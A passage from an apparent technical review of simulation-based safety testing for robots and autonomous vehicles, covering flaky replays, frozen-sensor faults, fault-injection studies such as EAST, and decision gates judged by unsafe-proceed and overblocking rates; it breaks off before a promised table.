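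Later studies mostly count flaky tests, which pass in some runs and fail in others although nothing has changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure. The researchers discarded these tests, which was reasonable because they were preparing training data. Doing so in a safety test would be risky, because the tests most likely to change result are those in which the vehicle only just stops in time.

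Newer studies report higher figures. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, which they attributed to unintended causes such as software bugs and the rendering engine. In a study by Amini and colleagues, cited by Valle and colleagues, soft flakiness affected between 4% and 68% of the generated tests, and hard flakiness reached 74% in some configurations. Rerunning the same tests could also change the number of failures found.

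These percentages do not form a trend, because the studies used different tests and definitions. They do show that the problem continued after 2021.

One response is to look for failures that don't depend on a single simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search that runs every test in more than one simulator and favours tests that produce a failure with similar measurements in each. Such failures are less likely to be quirks of one program. However, the search may pass over a real failure if only one of the simulators models it properly.

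Valle and colleagues instead try to make each failure easier to reproduce. They start from delta debugging, a method that cuts a failing test into pieces and keeps any smaller version that still fails. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear. Delta debugging normally runs each smaller version once, which does not work if the failure is flaky. If a failure appears in 60% of runs, a single run wrongly rejects 40% of the cuts that preserve the failure, and the chance of accepting ten such cuts in a row is less than 1%. Valle and colleagues therefore run each smaller version repeatedly and check statistically whether it produces the same kind of failure as the original.

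Valle and colleagues tried this on the elevator system and on a small rover controlled by a neural network and simulated in Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the original ones. They attribute this to the cuts, which removed parts of the run that only added random variation. This is plausible, since small differences have less time to grow in a shorter run. Selection may also have helped, because the method keeps the versions in which the failure keeps appearing. For a test with a frozen sensor, the result is a reason to start the script shortly before the fault, without a long drive first.

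### A thousand identical logs

Qin and colleagues got their matching event logs by attaching the cup to the gripper while the arm carried it to a tray. They wanted to test the software gates, and they describe how the simulated physics could interfere with that test. In their example, the gripper touches the cup with a brief force of 87 newtons in the second run of a demonstration. The cup slips and clips the edge of the table, and the log shows a recovery action that was not in the first run. An engineer watching can't tell whether the gates or the simulator caused the extra action.

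Their solution applies while the arm carries the cup. On every physics step, a program of about 220 lines sets the cup's pose, meaning its position and orientation, from the pose of the gripper:

cup pose = T(gripper pose)

The program records T, a fixed offset, when the gripper takes hold of the cup. Contact forces do not affect the cup's position while the gripper carries it, so the cup cannot slip. Ordinary physics applies before and after the carrying phase.

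They compared this version with a baseline in which the simulator calculated the grip. Every replay used the same script and the same seed.

| Experiment | Runs | Cup attached to gripper | Grip simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 1,000 for each version | 1 hash | 584 hashes |
| Time steps of 1, 2, 5 and 10 ms | 200 per setting | 1 hash | 98.5% of runs differed from the most common log at every setting |
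| Gripping and release up to 10 steps early or late | 1,400 | 1 hash | Not tested |
| One, two or three cups | 500 for each number of cups | 1 hash for each number of cups | Not tested |

In the baseline at standard settings, the most common log appeared in only 7 of the 1,000 runs. Qin and colleagues had expected 30% to 40% of the logs to differ, based on five earlier runs done by hand. They attribute the variation to MuJoCo's contact solver because changing the time step did not remove it.

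### Whether the contact solver caused the variation

MuJoCo's manual is the reason to doubt this explanation. According to its section on reproducibility, reloading the same complete state and calculating the next step should give an identical result, including the contacts. The guarantee applies only within a single version of MuJoCo, and the study used only version 3.1.4. If the manual is right, contact can enlarge a difference between two runs, but something else has to create it.

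An experiment with SimuGuard, the auditing tool in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, supports the manual. SimuGuard replays recorded commands instead of using live decisions, so it mainly tests whether the physics repeats.

Two of the benchmarks that SimuGuard supports, LIBERO and RoboCasa, run on MuJoCo and involve a gripper handling objects. Replays of both match the recordings bit for bit. For LIBERO, the tool also has to restore the warm start, because a layer of benchmark software overwrites it between steps. Exact replays would not be possible if MuJoCo's contact solver produced random noise.

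The paper by Qin and colleagues does not establish what else could have varied, but the computer's clock is one of several candidates. Runs with one, two and three attached cups took about 3.41, 6.81 and 10.22 seconds of real time. Such regular times suggest, but don't prove, that the program waits for a timer. If the gripper commands follow real time while the physics runs at its own pace, a command may arrive at a different physics step in each run.

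Leftover state could also make replays differ. A program that resets the positions and velocities between runs, but not the warm start, would begin each run slightly differently. Sensor noise is another possible cause. According to an older edition of MuJoCo's manual, optional sensor noise comes from a general random number generator, which the engine seeds when it compiles the model. If the study's program turned this noise on and ran many replays without reseeding the generator, each replay would get different noise.

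Qin and colleagues also give a formal argument that their simplified version must repeat. The argument cannot settle whether replays repeat, because it assumes that the contact solver is the only source of variation.

The constant 98.5% in the experiment with different time steps is also weak evidence. It means that the most common log appeared in 3 of 200 runs. Suppose each run produced one of 840 equally likely logs at random. A thousand runs would then produce about 585 different logs on average, close to the 584 that Qin and colleagues observed. In 200 runs, the most common log would most often appear three times. Any randomness that spreads the runs over several hundred possible logs could therefore give the same figure at every time step, whether or not the randomness came from contact.

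A direct test would start the baseline twice from the same complete state, apply the same recorded commands at the same physics steps, and compare the results. If they matched bit for bit, the variation would have to come from outside the physics engine. The published code specifies the MuJoCo version needed for a rerun. Its quick check takes about a second but only reads stored summary figures, without running the simulator.

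### How the log makes equality easier

The 1,000 identical hashes from the simplified version are weaker evidence about the physics than they appear. The log leaves out clock times and rounds the cup's position to the millimetre. At the end of each run, the program also places the attached cup at a fixed target on the tray, so the log records a final position that the program set. The arm could therefore take a slightly different path in two runs without changing the hash.

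All 2,900 runs of the simplified version on Ubuntu gave the same hashes as those on macOS, although according to the current MuJoCo manual, paths will probably differ between operating systems. The hashes most likely matched because the log contains very little that small differences in the physics could change.

Rounding can also make two runs look more different than they are. If the cup stops at 12.4999 millimetres in one run and 12.5001 in another, the log records 12 and 13, which produce completely different hashes. The 584 different hashes therefore don't show how far apart the cups were in the baseline. For a safety test, a list of final positions and events would be more useful than the number of hashes, because a cup that lands a millimetre to the left matters much less than one that lands on the floor.

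### Demonstrations that no longer replay

Recorded commands can also fail to produce the original outcome. In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) replayed demonstrations from four LIBERO task suites and used only those that still succeeded, which left 28 in Goal, 26 in Spatial, 28 in Object and 23 in Long.

A recorded sequence of commands runs in an open loop, so the arm cannot correct its path if a cup stands a few millimetres from where it stood in the recording. A different version of the physics engine can alone cause such a difference.

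Tai needed working replays to test the effect of a wrong setting. Many robot policies output a scaled number z for each direction of movement, and the robot's software converts it into a physical command a:

a = q₀₁ + z (q₉₉ − q₀₁)

q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that movement in a set of training data, roughly its smallest and largest values. If they are −10 and 10 millimetres, an output of z = 0.5 means no movement. With values of −10 and 30 millimetres from a different data set, the same output moves the arm by 10 millimetres.

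In the Goal suite, Tai replaced the correct conversion values step by step with those of another data set. The number of successful replays went from 28 to 17, 7, 0 and then 2. In the Spatial suite, replacing the values completely reduced the number from 26 to 0. The policy's outputs stayed the same throughout, so the conversion caused the failures.

The starting score was 28 out of 28 because Tai had already removed the demonstrations that failed with the correct values. This makes the comparison clean, but a measure of how often recorded demonstrations replay successfully would have to include the removed ones. The experiment also shows that a replay's record has to include the conversion values, because a deterministic test with the wrong values would repeat perfectly while testing a robot that moves differently from the real one.

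### What simpler physics gains and loses

With the simplified physics, a change in the log after a gate is updated is evidence that the update caused it. In the baseline, almost any two logs differed even without an update, so comparing hashes would not reveal a broken gate. Both versions took about 3.41 seconds per run, so the simplification added almost no computing time.

With this method, some of the safety software never runs. A cup that cannot slip will not fall while the arm is carrying it, so it cannot trigger the recovery action. A mistake in the recovery code could therefore go undetected through a thousand identical passes. Qin and colleagues advise against using their method to test grip, train robot policies, or check whether results transfer to real robots. In mixed tasks, they would simplify only the parts that are irrelevant to the question being tested.

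A tester could recover some of the lost coverage by scripting the slip. For example, the program might detach the cup at physics step 800 and let it fall under ordinary physics. The cup would then drop at the same moment in every run, and the gates would have to respond. This would test the response to a slip, but not how often the gripper drops a cup.

SimuGuard keeps the full physics and records more of the inputs. In one simulator, its monitoring adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing time to each 4-millisecond physics step, or roughly 2 to 3 seconds for every simulated second. That delay is acceptable when investigating a failure, but it is a heavy burden across thousands of routine tests.

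A developer could use the simplified physics to check the gates after every code change, and run tests with a simulated grip less often, varying the seed, cup weight and friction. The developer would then report how often the cup slipped and whether the arm stopped each time.

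## Replay experiments on sensor loss

A faulty sensor may keep sending data that are old, shifted, noisy or incomplete, and software that handles one of these faults may miss another. Several published experiments add noise or hide part of a camera image, but few freeze a sensor's output, although this is among the hardest faults for a robot to notice.

### Six kinds of sensor fault

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at 1.2 metres per second, and its laser scanner develops a fault when the wall is 5 metres away. One second later, the true distance is 3.8 metres, and the software might receive the following data.

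| Fault | Reading after one second | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing new | A timer |
| Frozen value | 5.0 m, again and again | The robot has moved but the reading hasn't changed |
| Delay of 0.5 s | 4.4 m | The time at which the scanner took the measurement |
| Bias of 0.3 m | 4.1 m | A second sensor, or a landmark at a known distance |
| Noise | Around 3.8 m, such as 3.7 m or 3.9 m | Scatter between successive readings |
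| Partial occlusion | 3.8 m to the wall, but no view to the left | A gap that always lies in the same direction |

Silence is the easiest sensor failure to detect, because a watchdog only has to check whether each message arrives on time. A frozen scanner still sends correctly formatted messages on time, but they repeat a distance that was correct when it froze. Repetition alone doesn't prove a fault, because a healthy scanner also sends almost the same distance repeatedly when the robot is parked in front of the wall.

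Real sensors always have some noise, so two healthy scans rarely agree to the last digit. Software can therefore raise an alarm when it receives exactly the same scan several times in a row. In a simulator without sensor noise, this check raises false alarms because a healthy scanner on a parked robot returns identical scans. The replay needs seeded noise to test the check properly.

A delay in sensor data can look like a bias: when the robot approaches the wall at a steady 1.2 metres per second, data that are half a second old make the wall seem 0.6 metres too far away. A timer that detects gaps between messages will detect only the gap at the start of the delay, so the software has to compare the time of each measurement with the current time.

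*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that a directional bias, created by turning a laser scanner slightly out of position, could lead the driving system Apollo to violate safety rules in simulation.

The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* provides 94 ready-made faults for cameras, laser scanners and radar, each at four levels of severity. It schedules them in bursts of consecutive faulty frames and labels every frame with the fault it contains. These labels are well suited to checking the output of fault-detection software. But the published examples apply the faults open-loop to a recorded drive, so they can't show whether a vehicle would have stopped in time.

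### Cross-checks and fallback modes

To catch a frozen scanner, the software can compare its readings with the movement of the wheels:

r = | (d₀ − d) − s |

Here d₀ is the distance to the wall when the check begins, d is the current reading, and s is how far the wheels have moved the robot since then. If the scanner is healthy, r stays close to zero, but if it has frozen, r equals s because d never changes.

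If the alarm goes off at r = 0.3 metres, the robot travels 0.3 metres before it detects the freeze, whatever its speed. That takes a quarter of a second at 1.2 metres per second and three seconds at 0.1 metres per second. With the brakes from the earlier stopping example, the faster robot needs another 0.48 metres to stop, or 0.78 metres in all. A lower threshold would shorten this distance, but wheel slip and sensor noise would then cause more false alarms.

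The check raises a false alarm when the robot follows a person walking at the same speed, because a healthy reading then stays constant. It also misses a constant bias, which adds the same amount to d₀ and d and so cancels out. Detecting that bias requires a second source of distance measurements.

Many robots combine several sensors so that they can carry on when one fails. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that combining them can mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. A replay that only checks whether the robot stayed on course would pass a robot that lost its backup and did not report it. The oracle should also check whether the software reported the fault.

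When the software detects a fault, it can switch to a fallback mode, a simpler or more cautious way of operating. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a ladder of four responses. The robot can stop safely, reverse to the last position from which it had an acceptable action, plan again with more options, or ask a person to take over by remote control. The design assumes that braking is acceptable in every state the robot may operate in.

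According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), cutting the power to some robots may release a load or make them unstable. A robot that asks a person for help needs a safe way to wait if the person takes longer to respond than the robot's safety margin allows.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* also calls for developers to report how often a robot falls back, alongside how often it collides. Frequent fallbacks can be a sign of overblocking.

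### A verified stop function that depends on its scanner

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a separate safety program to a four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear site. The program's only rule is to stop the robot if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A small intermediary program passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but sends a speed of zero when it receives a stop request.

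They verified the rule with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program. In the notation used earlier, the property is:

G( tooClose ⇒ F stopped )

Whenever the program registers that an obstacle is too close, it must later register that the robot has stopped. A separate proof showed that a simplified model of the intermediary sends zero speed after a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

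The property contains no deadline, because the model checker could not handle explicit times, so a robot that stopped a minute later would still satisfy it. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters because a robot with the brakes from the stopping example could stop within 5 centimetres only from 0.39 metres per second or less, even if it reacted instantly.

Sensor loss exposes a larger gap. The safety program uses the same scanner as the navigation software and checks the distance only when a new scan arrives. If the scanner stops sending scans, the check doesn't run. If it keeps repeating a scan with no nearby obstacles, the shortest distance stays above 5 centimetres. In both cases "tooClose" never becomes true, so the robot satisfies the formula even if it drives into a wall.

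The intermediary has a similar weakness. It lets the robot keep driving when no new stop requests arrive, so it can't distinguish a safety program that has crashed from one that has found no obstacle. Benjumea and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept and say that a final version should use separate computers and redundant sensors.

The robot had to visit three inspection points and return, both in a simulated nuclear store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the simulation, the safety program stepped in so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot out of unsafe areas. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time one came within the threshold distance. The scanner was working in all these tests, so they provide no evidence about sensor loss.

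Benjumea and colleagues also warn that stopping does not always make a robot safe, particularly near a hazardous location. For example, a robot that halts beside a strong source of radiation might break down there and have to be fetched by hand. An oracle that only checks for zero speed would pass this run. To fail the run, the oracle would need rules for where the robot may stand and how soon it must leave other places.

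### EAST and its eight faults

EAST, published in 2026, is a much larger set of experiments. Tian and colleagues tested two learned policies, ACT and RDT, in RoboTwin, a simulation of a two-armed robot. They used six tasks: handing over a block, hitting a block with a hammer, putting a container on a plate, placing a burger and fries, opening a microwave, and adjusting a bottle. Both policies use camera images and the robot's joint positions, and RDT also follows a written instruction.

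EAST introduces faults with eight operators, which are small programs that each change one part of the test.

| Operator | What it changes | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Op1 | Masks the target object in the camera image | Observation |
| Op2 | Removes the target from the instruction | Instruction |
| Op3 | Swaps objects, roles or arms in the instruction | Instruction |
| Op4 | Moves or turns an object | Scene |
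| Op5 | Changes the friction of an object or contact | Scene |
| Op6 | Overrides a gripper command | Action |
| Op7 | Delays the commands to one arm | Action and timing |
| Op8 | Changes when one arm lets go during a handover | Timing |

Of the eight operators, only Op1 corrupts what the robot observes, and its effect is closest to partial occlusion. The other seven leave the cameras working, so they do not test sensor loss. None of the eight freezes or cuts off a camera feed.

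Before any test runs, EAST fixes the full list of tests and their order, settings and seeds. After each run, it counts the test as invalid if the records don't show that the requested change was made. It then checks whether the policy encountered the intended challenge. A change to a handover, for example, has no effect if the robot drops the block first. Finally, EAST gives separate verdicts on safety and on whether the robot completed the task.

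In the main comparison, Tian and colleagues allowed 600 attempts, of which 515 produced valid tests. In 392 of these the challenge reached the policy, and 182 ended in a safety failure. In 82 runs the robot completed its task despite a safety violation, so a test based only on task completion would have passed them.

These totals combine all eight operators. A separate experiment with 200 runs per operator provides more useful evidence on observations. With Op1, the masked target reached the policy in 150 of the 200 runs, and 85 runs ended in a safety failure.

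It is less clear how many of the failures the faults caused. In that experiment, Op2, Op3, Op4, Op5 and Op7 each had 67 or 68 safety failures in 200 runs. Removing a word from an instruction and changing an object's friction are very different faults, so such similar counts would be surprising if each fault caused its own failures. The policies may mishandle objects in many runs even without a fault.

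The 600 runs without a fault can't rule this out, even though they produced no safety failures. EAST counts a safety failure only if the policy has met an injected challenge, so a run without a fault records no safety failures even if the robot drops objects. A fairer baseline would apply the same rules about drops, collisions and misplaced objects to the fault-free runs.

Tian and colleagues also compared EAST with random selection from the permitted faults. In each of five repetitions, EAST generated tests for all 74 possible combinations of task, policy and operator, while random selection covered 59 to 63. Despite its lower coverage, random selection uncovered 39 distinct patterns of safety failure, compared with 27 for EAST.

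The oracle reads the simulator's own state, so masking the camera image does not affect it, but errors in the simulated physics can. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* audits simulations, including RoboTwin, for such errors. EAST could count such an error as an unsafe drop.

### Case 06, a completed task with a safety failure

Tian and colleagues describe one run, Case 06, in detail. RDT's task was to put a container on a plate. Op3 reversed the instruction, and the log recorded that the policy received "place the plate on the container".

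At log position 1, the oracle recorded an incorrect placement, which it defines as any release with the centres of the container and plate more than 5 centimetres apart horizontally or 3 centimetres vertically. The run continued, and at position 121 the simulator reported the original task as complete, which all 25 later checks confirmed. EAST therefore recorded both a completed task and a safety failure.

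This case shows why the two verdicts need to be separate, since the final scene contains no sign of the earlier release. It is unclear how dangerous that release was, because the account omits what the robot was holding at position 1 and how far anything fell. The incorrect placement comes so early in the log that the oracle may even have mistaken the open gripper at the start for a release. However, position 1 may not be the first instant, since the labels may count calls to the policy, each of which produces a series of movements. A recording of the gripper's contacts would settle whether the robot released anything.

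The success check is also for the original task, so the robot passed even though it did the opposite of what the altered instruction said.

### What counted as a matching replay

Tian and colleagues replayed each of the 1,600 runs from the 200-run experiments once, with the same settings and seeds, and all the replays matched. They also chose eight cases that covered a wide range of tasks, faults and outcomes, and replayed each once exactly and ten times with a different policy seed. All 88 replays matched as well.

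A replay counted as a match if it showed the same safety-relevant behaviour, as judged by rules set in advance. The movements and simulator state did not have to be the same at every step. This standard is reasonable for a claim such as "the robot released the container in the wrong place", but it would be too loose for the earlier stopping test.

The 80 replays with new seeds are limited evidence that the behaviour did not depend on one lucky or unlucky random choice. Fifty of them, from five of the eight cases, used ACT, which normally makes no random choices when it controls a robot, so changing the seed may have changed nothing. The other 30 used RDT, which starts each plan from random numbers, and are more informative. But if the behaviour appeared in only 74% of runs, all ten replays of a case would still match about one time in twenty.

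*CALVIN-MAX* (2026) uses a stricter standard to study changes that occur while a simulated robot arm is working. One of its tests adds noise to the camera images and covers 10% of them just before the arm grasps an object. The study also replays runs up to the same moment without changing anything, to find out whether a different result comes from the change or from the replay itself.

Of 293 such replays, 283 matched the original bit for bit, and 290 had the same outcome for every instruction. The other three had a different outcome for at least one instruction, although nothing had changed. That is about 1% of replays, so a camera fault that altered 1% of outcomes would be hard to distinguish from imperfect replay. EAST's looser standard can't reveal differences this small.

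### A frozen warning signal

Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, simulated an agent that might remind an elderly person to take medicine. The agent has a warning flag that should switch from 0 to 1 when an observation differs too much from what its designers expected. In the simulated failure, the flag stays at 0 even though there is a risk. The paper's term for this is a sensor freeze, although no sensor data froze.

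They added a second signal, a regret score calculated from how the user responds to the agent:

R = min( 1, P × S / T ), where P = 0.1 e^(0.15 n)

Here n is the number of recent prompts, S rises when the user answers slowly, refuses or gives up, and T is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1. In the paper's example, a resident takes 15 seconds to answer instead of the expected 5. The score is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five. A sixth would raise it above 0.6, the threshold at which the agent must interrupt its task, switch to a fail-safe mode or call a person.

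They measure failure by the "trust bankruptcy rate", which they treat as the share of runs that end in a silent failure. They give no formula for it, but the name suggests that the user's trust runs out before the agent steps in. They ran each version of the agent with 100 seeds, for 100 steps per seed.

| Version | Runs ending in silent failure | Average steps before the agent stepped in |
|---|---|---|
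| Regret score with changing trust | 0% | 4.1 |
| Regret score with fixed trust | 34% | 28.7 |
| Warning flag only | 96% | 72.0 |

The 96% largely follows from the test's design, because an agent whose only warning signal is stuck at 0 has nothing to respond to. Oddly, this version still stepped in sometimes. The settings listed with the results include a 20% chance of a surprise at each step, so the signal may not have been stuck throughout.

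The regret score worked because it didn't depend on the frozen signal, just as the wheels provide an independent check on a frozen scanner. But the simulated user caused friction with a probability of 70% at every step, so the score would have risen quickly with or without danger. Almohammadi and colleagues report no false alarms but acknowledge that they counted an alarm as false only if the score was below its threshold, not if the situation was harmless. The experiment used only synthetic data and no robot. If a real robot's camera froze while a cooperative user answered every prompt, the score would stay low and the robot might still drive into something.

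### Studies with wheeled robots and drones

Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, simulated a small racing car overtaking a slower one. One controller follows a planned line and another steers towards gaps in the laser scan. A neural network decides how much weight α, between 0 and 1, to give the gap controller:

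command = (1 − α) × planned line + α × gap

A safety monitor stops the car if an obstacle is too close or the data are too old.

The script fixed the overtaking scenario and a base level of noise, delay and missing scans, and varied how often the scanner falsely detected something close ahead. These false readings test for overblocking, because they can make the monitor stop a car when the road is clear. Delay can have the opposite effect by making an obstacle seem farther away. If the data were 200 milliseconds old, for example, a car driving at 5 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle would register it as a metre too far away.

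The program that judges each run reads the original scan, so the injected faults cannot affect its judgements. But in the published list of connections, the gap controller also reads the original scan, and only the neural network receives the faulty one. Developers can change these connections when they start the programs, so the experiment may have used different ones. If it ran as listed, the car still had accurate scans for avoiding obstacles, and the results would overstate its robustness.

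*ROS Help Desk* (2025) uses a small wheeled robot that navigates indoors in a simulator. A program between the sensors and the rest of the software corrupts, drops or delays messages, and the tester sets how severe and frequent the faults are. The aim is to see whether an AI assistant can diagnose the fault, so a correct diagnosis would count as a success even if the robot had hit a wall.

Drone research offers less on this question. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) uses simulation and brief disturbances to a processor's voltage to attack the safety routines of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, but it does not test faulty sensors.

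### How much position error a ship can tolerate

Most of these tests treat a fault as either present or absent. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, increased the error step by step to find out how accurate a ship's sensing needs to be. In their closed-loop simulator, a ship has to avoid another vessel that either crosses its path or approaches head-on. They kept the ships, the routes and the calm, open water the same, added random noise to the other vessel's reported position, and ran 1,000 simulations at each noise level.

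Without noise, the ships in the crossing case passed 358 metres apart on average. When the noise had a standard deviation of 8 metres or more, the average fell to about 330 metres. The head-on case was less sensitive, and its average fell from 374 to about 365 metres once the standard deviation exceeded 15 metres. A designer who wanted an average of at least 350 metres in both cases would therefore have to keep the standard deviation below 8 metres.

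Løvoll and colleagues also counted course changes of more than 10 degrees, because the rules for preventing collisions at sea call for few and obvious manoeuvres. The ship made more of these changes with noise in both cases. Even without noise, it made about seven in the crossing case and three in the head-on case, which the researchers attribute to a weakness in the avoidance software.

An average over 1,000 runs can hide a near collision. Løvoll and colleagues also report the spread of the distances, but for a safety claim the closest pass would be more useful, along with the seed needed to replay it. The type of error matters too, because random noise partly averages out when the software tracks a ship over time, but a constant bias of 20 metres would not. Løvoll and colleagues leave realistic sensor failures to future work, so their results do not cover a reported position that freezes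 while the other ship keeps moving.

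## Replay experiments on conflicting information

A robot can receive two pieces of information that cannot both be true, even when all its sensors work. Its software then has to decide which one, if either, to act on.

### Sensors, records and instructions

Two sensors can disagree, as in the earlier glass door example. The software then has to either identify which sensor is more reliable around glass or stop the robot.

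A robot's current observation can also conflict with a stored record. An inventory may list a spare part on shelf 3 while the robot's camera shows the shelf empty. The newer information is usually right, but a box might be hiding the part. *When Memory Lies* (2026) sets up this kind of conflict in a small grid world. A simulated agent first takes 20 random walks through the grid, leaving a written note about each cell it visits. Some cells then change, and the agent has to find its way with notes that are partly out of date. It can always see the whole grid, so it never needs an old note to know what a cell contains.

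*STALE* (2026), which tests language model assistants on 400 conflict scenarios, reports that a model can recognise an outdated memory and still not apply the new information. An oracle for a robot should therefore check what the robot did, as well as whether its log marks a record as outdated.

Finally, an instruction can conflict with the scene, as when someone asks for the cup in a drawer that contains no cup. (EAST's reversed instruction to put the plate on the container is a different problem, because a robot could in principle obey it.)

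### How a gate resolves a conflict

CoreSense, the system Li built to study such decisions, stores each piece of information as a claim. A claim has a property, a value, a source, a time, a scope, a weight and a pointer to the original record. The gate then checks scope, source, age and contradiction, in that order.

Suppose a robot arm is about to put a tray on shelf 3, which is safe only if the shelf is empty. The robot has four claims.

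| Claim | Source | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf 5 is occupied | Depth sensor | 1 second |
| Shelf 3 is empty | Inventory record | 1 day |
| Shelf 3 is empty | A language model's description of a photo | 1 second |
| Shelf 3 is occupied | Depth sensor | 1 second |

The scope check removes the claim about shelf 5. The source check ranks the depth sensor above the language model, because a model's inference may not override a direct measurement. The age check sets aside yesterday's inventory. The remaining information contradicts the planned action, so the gate blocks the arm.

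If the gate had only the inventory record, it would have the robot look again. If a weight sensor in the shelf contradicted the depth sensor, neither the source nor the age of the readings would resolve the conflict, so the gate would abstain or call a person.

The order of the checks affects how often the robot stops. If the gate checked for contradictions first, it would stop the robot whenever an old record conflicted with a new measurement, even though the record may just be out of date.

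### CoreSense with labelled cases

Li first tested the gate on two sets of prepared queries, without moving a robot. One set, CableTrace-120, comes from a wiring and sorting workflow. Ten of its 60 test queries describe normal operation, and the other fifty contain a problem, such as a missing detection or an old record that contradicts the present. Without the gate, the software let through ten of the fifty (20%), both with no memory and with each of three ways of searching the memory. With the gate, it let through none of the fifty and still accepted all ten normal queries.

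The other set, BotFails-200, uses the labels of recorded robot episodes from ten tasks. It has 40 normal and 40 abnormal test queries, and Li added a false claim that all was well to 20 of the abnormal ones. Software without a memory let 50% of the abnormal queries through, as it would if it accepted every false claim. The structured memory without the gate let 40% through and blocked 20% of the normal ones. Adding the gate reduced both figures to 0%.

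Three runs of each experiment produced identical decision files, so the gate's decisions are repeatable. Its perfect scores are limited evidence because the gate worked from labels and descriptions, so it never had to recognise a failure in an image, and because the same person wrote the rules and the test. The experiment shows that the rules do what their author intended when the information is correctly labelled.

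### CoreSense with recorded images

Li then replaced the labels on 40 of the recorded episodes, half of them normal, with classifications from a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text. The model received still frames from two cameras for each episode. It correctly classified 12 of the 20 abnormal episodes and 10 of the 20 normal ones, which is little better than guessing.

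The gate blocked all 40 episodes, so unsafe proceeds were 0% but overblocking was 100%. This fits the rules, because the model's verdict was a derived claim and the gate had no direct measurement to support it.

A looser version could request the second camera's view and proceeded if the model classified both views as normal with a confidence of at least 0.8. It let 14 episodes through, six of them abnormal, for an unsafe-proceed rate of 30% and an overblocking rate of 60%. Li also used 40 other episodes to choose a confidence threshold that would let through at most 5% of the abnormal ones. That threshold, 0.95, blocked everything again.

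The labelled cases test the rules alone, while the images test the rules together with perception. Developers need both tests because, if they ran only the combined test and it failed, they couldn't tell whether to repair the rules or the perception. Here the labelled cases had already shown that the rules work as intended, so the weak point was the image model.

The image model also had a median response time of 3.9 seconds. A robot driving at 1.2 metres per second would travel 4.7 metres in that time, so this kind of gate is suitable only for decisions that can wait.

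### Looking safe by refusing everything

A gate that blocks every action never lets an unsafe one through. Critics can therefore object that 0% unsafe proceeds may reflect excellent judgement or none at all. The usual reply is to report two rates from the same test:

U = unsafe cases let through / all unsafe cases

O = safe cases blocked / all safe cases

U is the rate of unsafe proceeding and O is the rate of overblocking. Cases where the right answer is to wait or ask count as unsafe to proceed.

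A gate that ignores all evidence and lets through a random share p of cases has, on average, U = p and O = 1 − p, so U + O = 100% whatever the value of p. A useful gate must have a much lower total. With the image model, U + O was 100% for the strict version of CoreSense and 90% for the looser version, so the looser version was only slightly better than random selection.

The sum of unsafe proceeds and overblocking only shows whether a gate does better than chance. It is not a fair measure of safety, because an unnecessary stop may waste a few seconds while an unsafe action may cause somebody to lose a hand. It makes more sense to set a limit for unsafe proceeds first and then choose the gate with the least overblocking among those that meet it.

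Li got closer to this with recordings from a UR3, a small industrial robot arm. A detector used motor currents, speeds and temperatures to identify protective stops, in which the arm's own safety system halts it. The gate let through 0% of the protective stops but blocked 36.1% of the other cases. It let through 61.9% of all cases, which implies that only about 3% of the test cases were protective stops. The 0% may therefore rest on few events and should be reported with a confidence interval.

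The same method failed for grip loss, when the arm drops or loses hold of an object. It let through 16.7% of grip-loss cases and blocked 69.7% of normal ones, so the two error rates summed to 86%. Measurements that reveal one kind of failure can be nearly useless for another, and averaging the results for both would have hidden this.

Li also simulated sensor signals for 300 faulty grasps and 200 safe ones, including 100 in which the only problem was a blocked camera view. With physical signals alone, the gate let ten faulty grasps through and blocked no safe ones. With the visual signal added, it let 14 faulty grasps through. The signals were generated without simulating the physics, so the results show how independent evidence can keep the gate from blocking safe grasps, but not how often it would do so on a real arm.

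### When a second look makes an error more likely

Asking the robot to look again sounds harmless, but it gives a wrong reading another chance to pass. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIER*, tested this with a gate for robot arms that combines vision and touch. (The first author of PIER has the same name as the author of CoreSense, so the two studies may not be independent.)

The gate lets an action proceed if

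v ≥ 0.70 ∧ c ≥ 0.65 ∧ s ≤ 0.35

Here v, c and s are scores for visual confidence, contact with the object and slipping, respectively. If a score fails or a touch reading is missing, the gate triggers one new observation per task stage and stops the action if that fails too. An overload signal stops the action immediately.

Li and colleagues checked 1,600 combinations of scores, overload signals, retry counts and operating modes. They chose values on both sides of each limit, such as 0.69 and 0.70 for vision, and found no violation of the declared rules. The check covered only these values and did not include a program that resets the retry count and so gets more than one extra look.

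They also ran a scripted trace of five events, in which the gate's decisions were look again, proceed, look again, proceed and stop. At the third event, the visual and contact scores were 0.90 and 0.91, but a slip score of 0.82 contradicted them, so the gate requested a new observation. 20 milliseconds later, the slip score was 0.07, and the gate let the action proceed. The log contains the reasons and evidence for both decisions, which would help an engineer investigate them. But the script supplied the lower slip score, so the trace doesn't show that a second look helps in practice.

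A separate test with 1,200 synthetic traces addresses this. For each condition, the action was justified in 120 traces and unjustified in another 120. Each pair of numbers in the table lists the unjustified actions let through, then the justified actions blocked.

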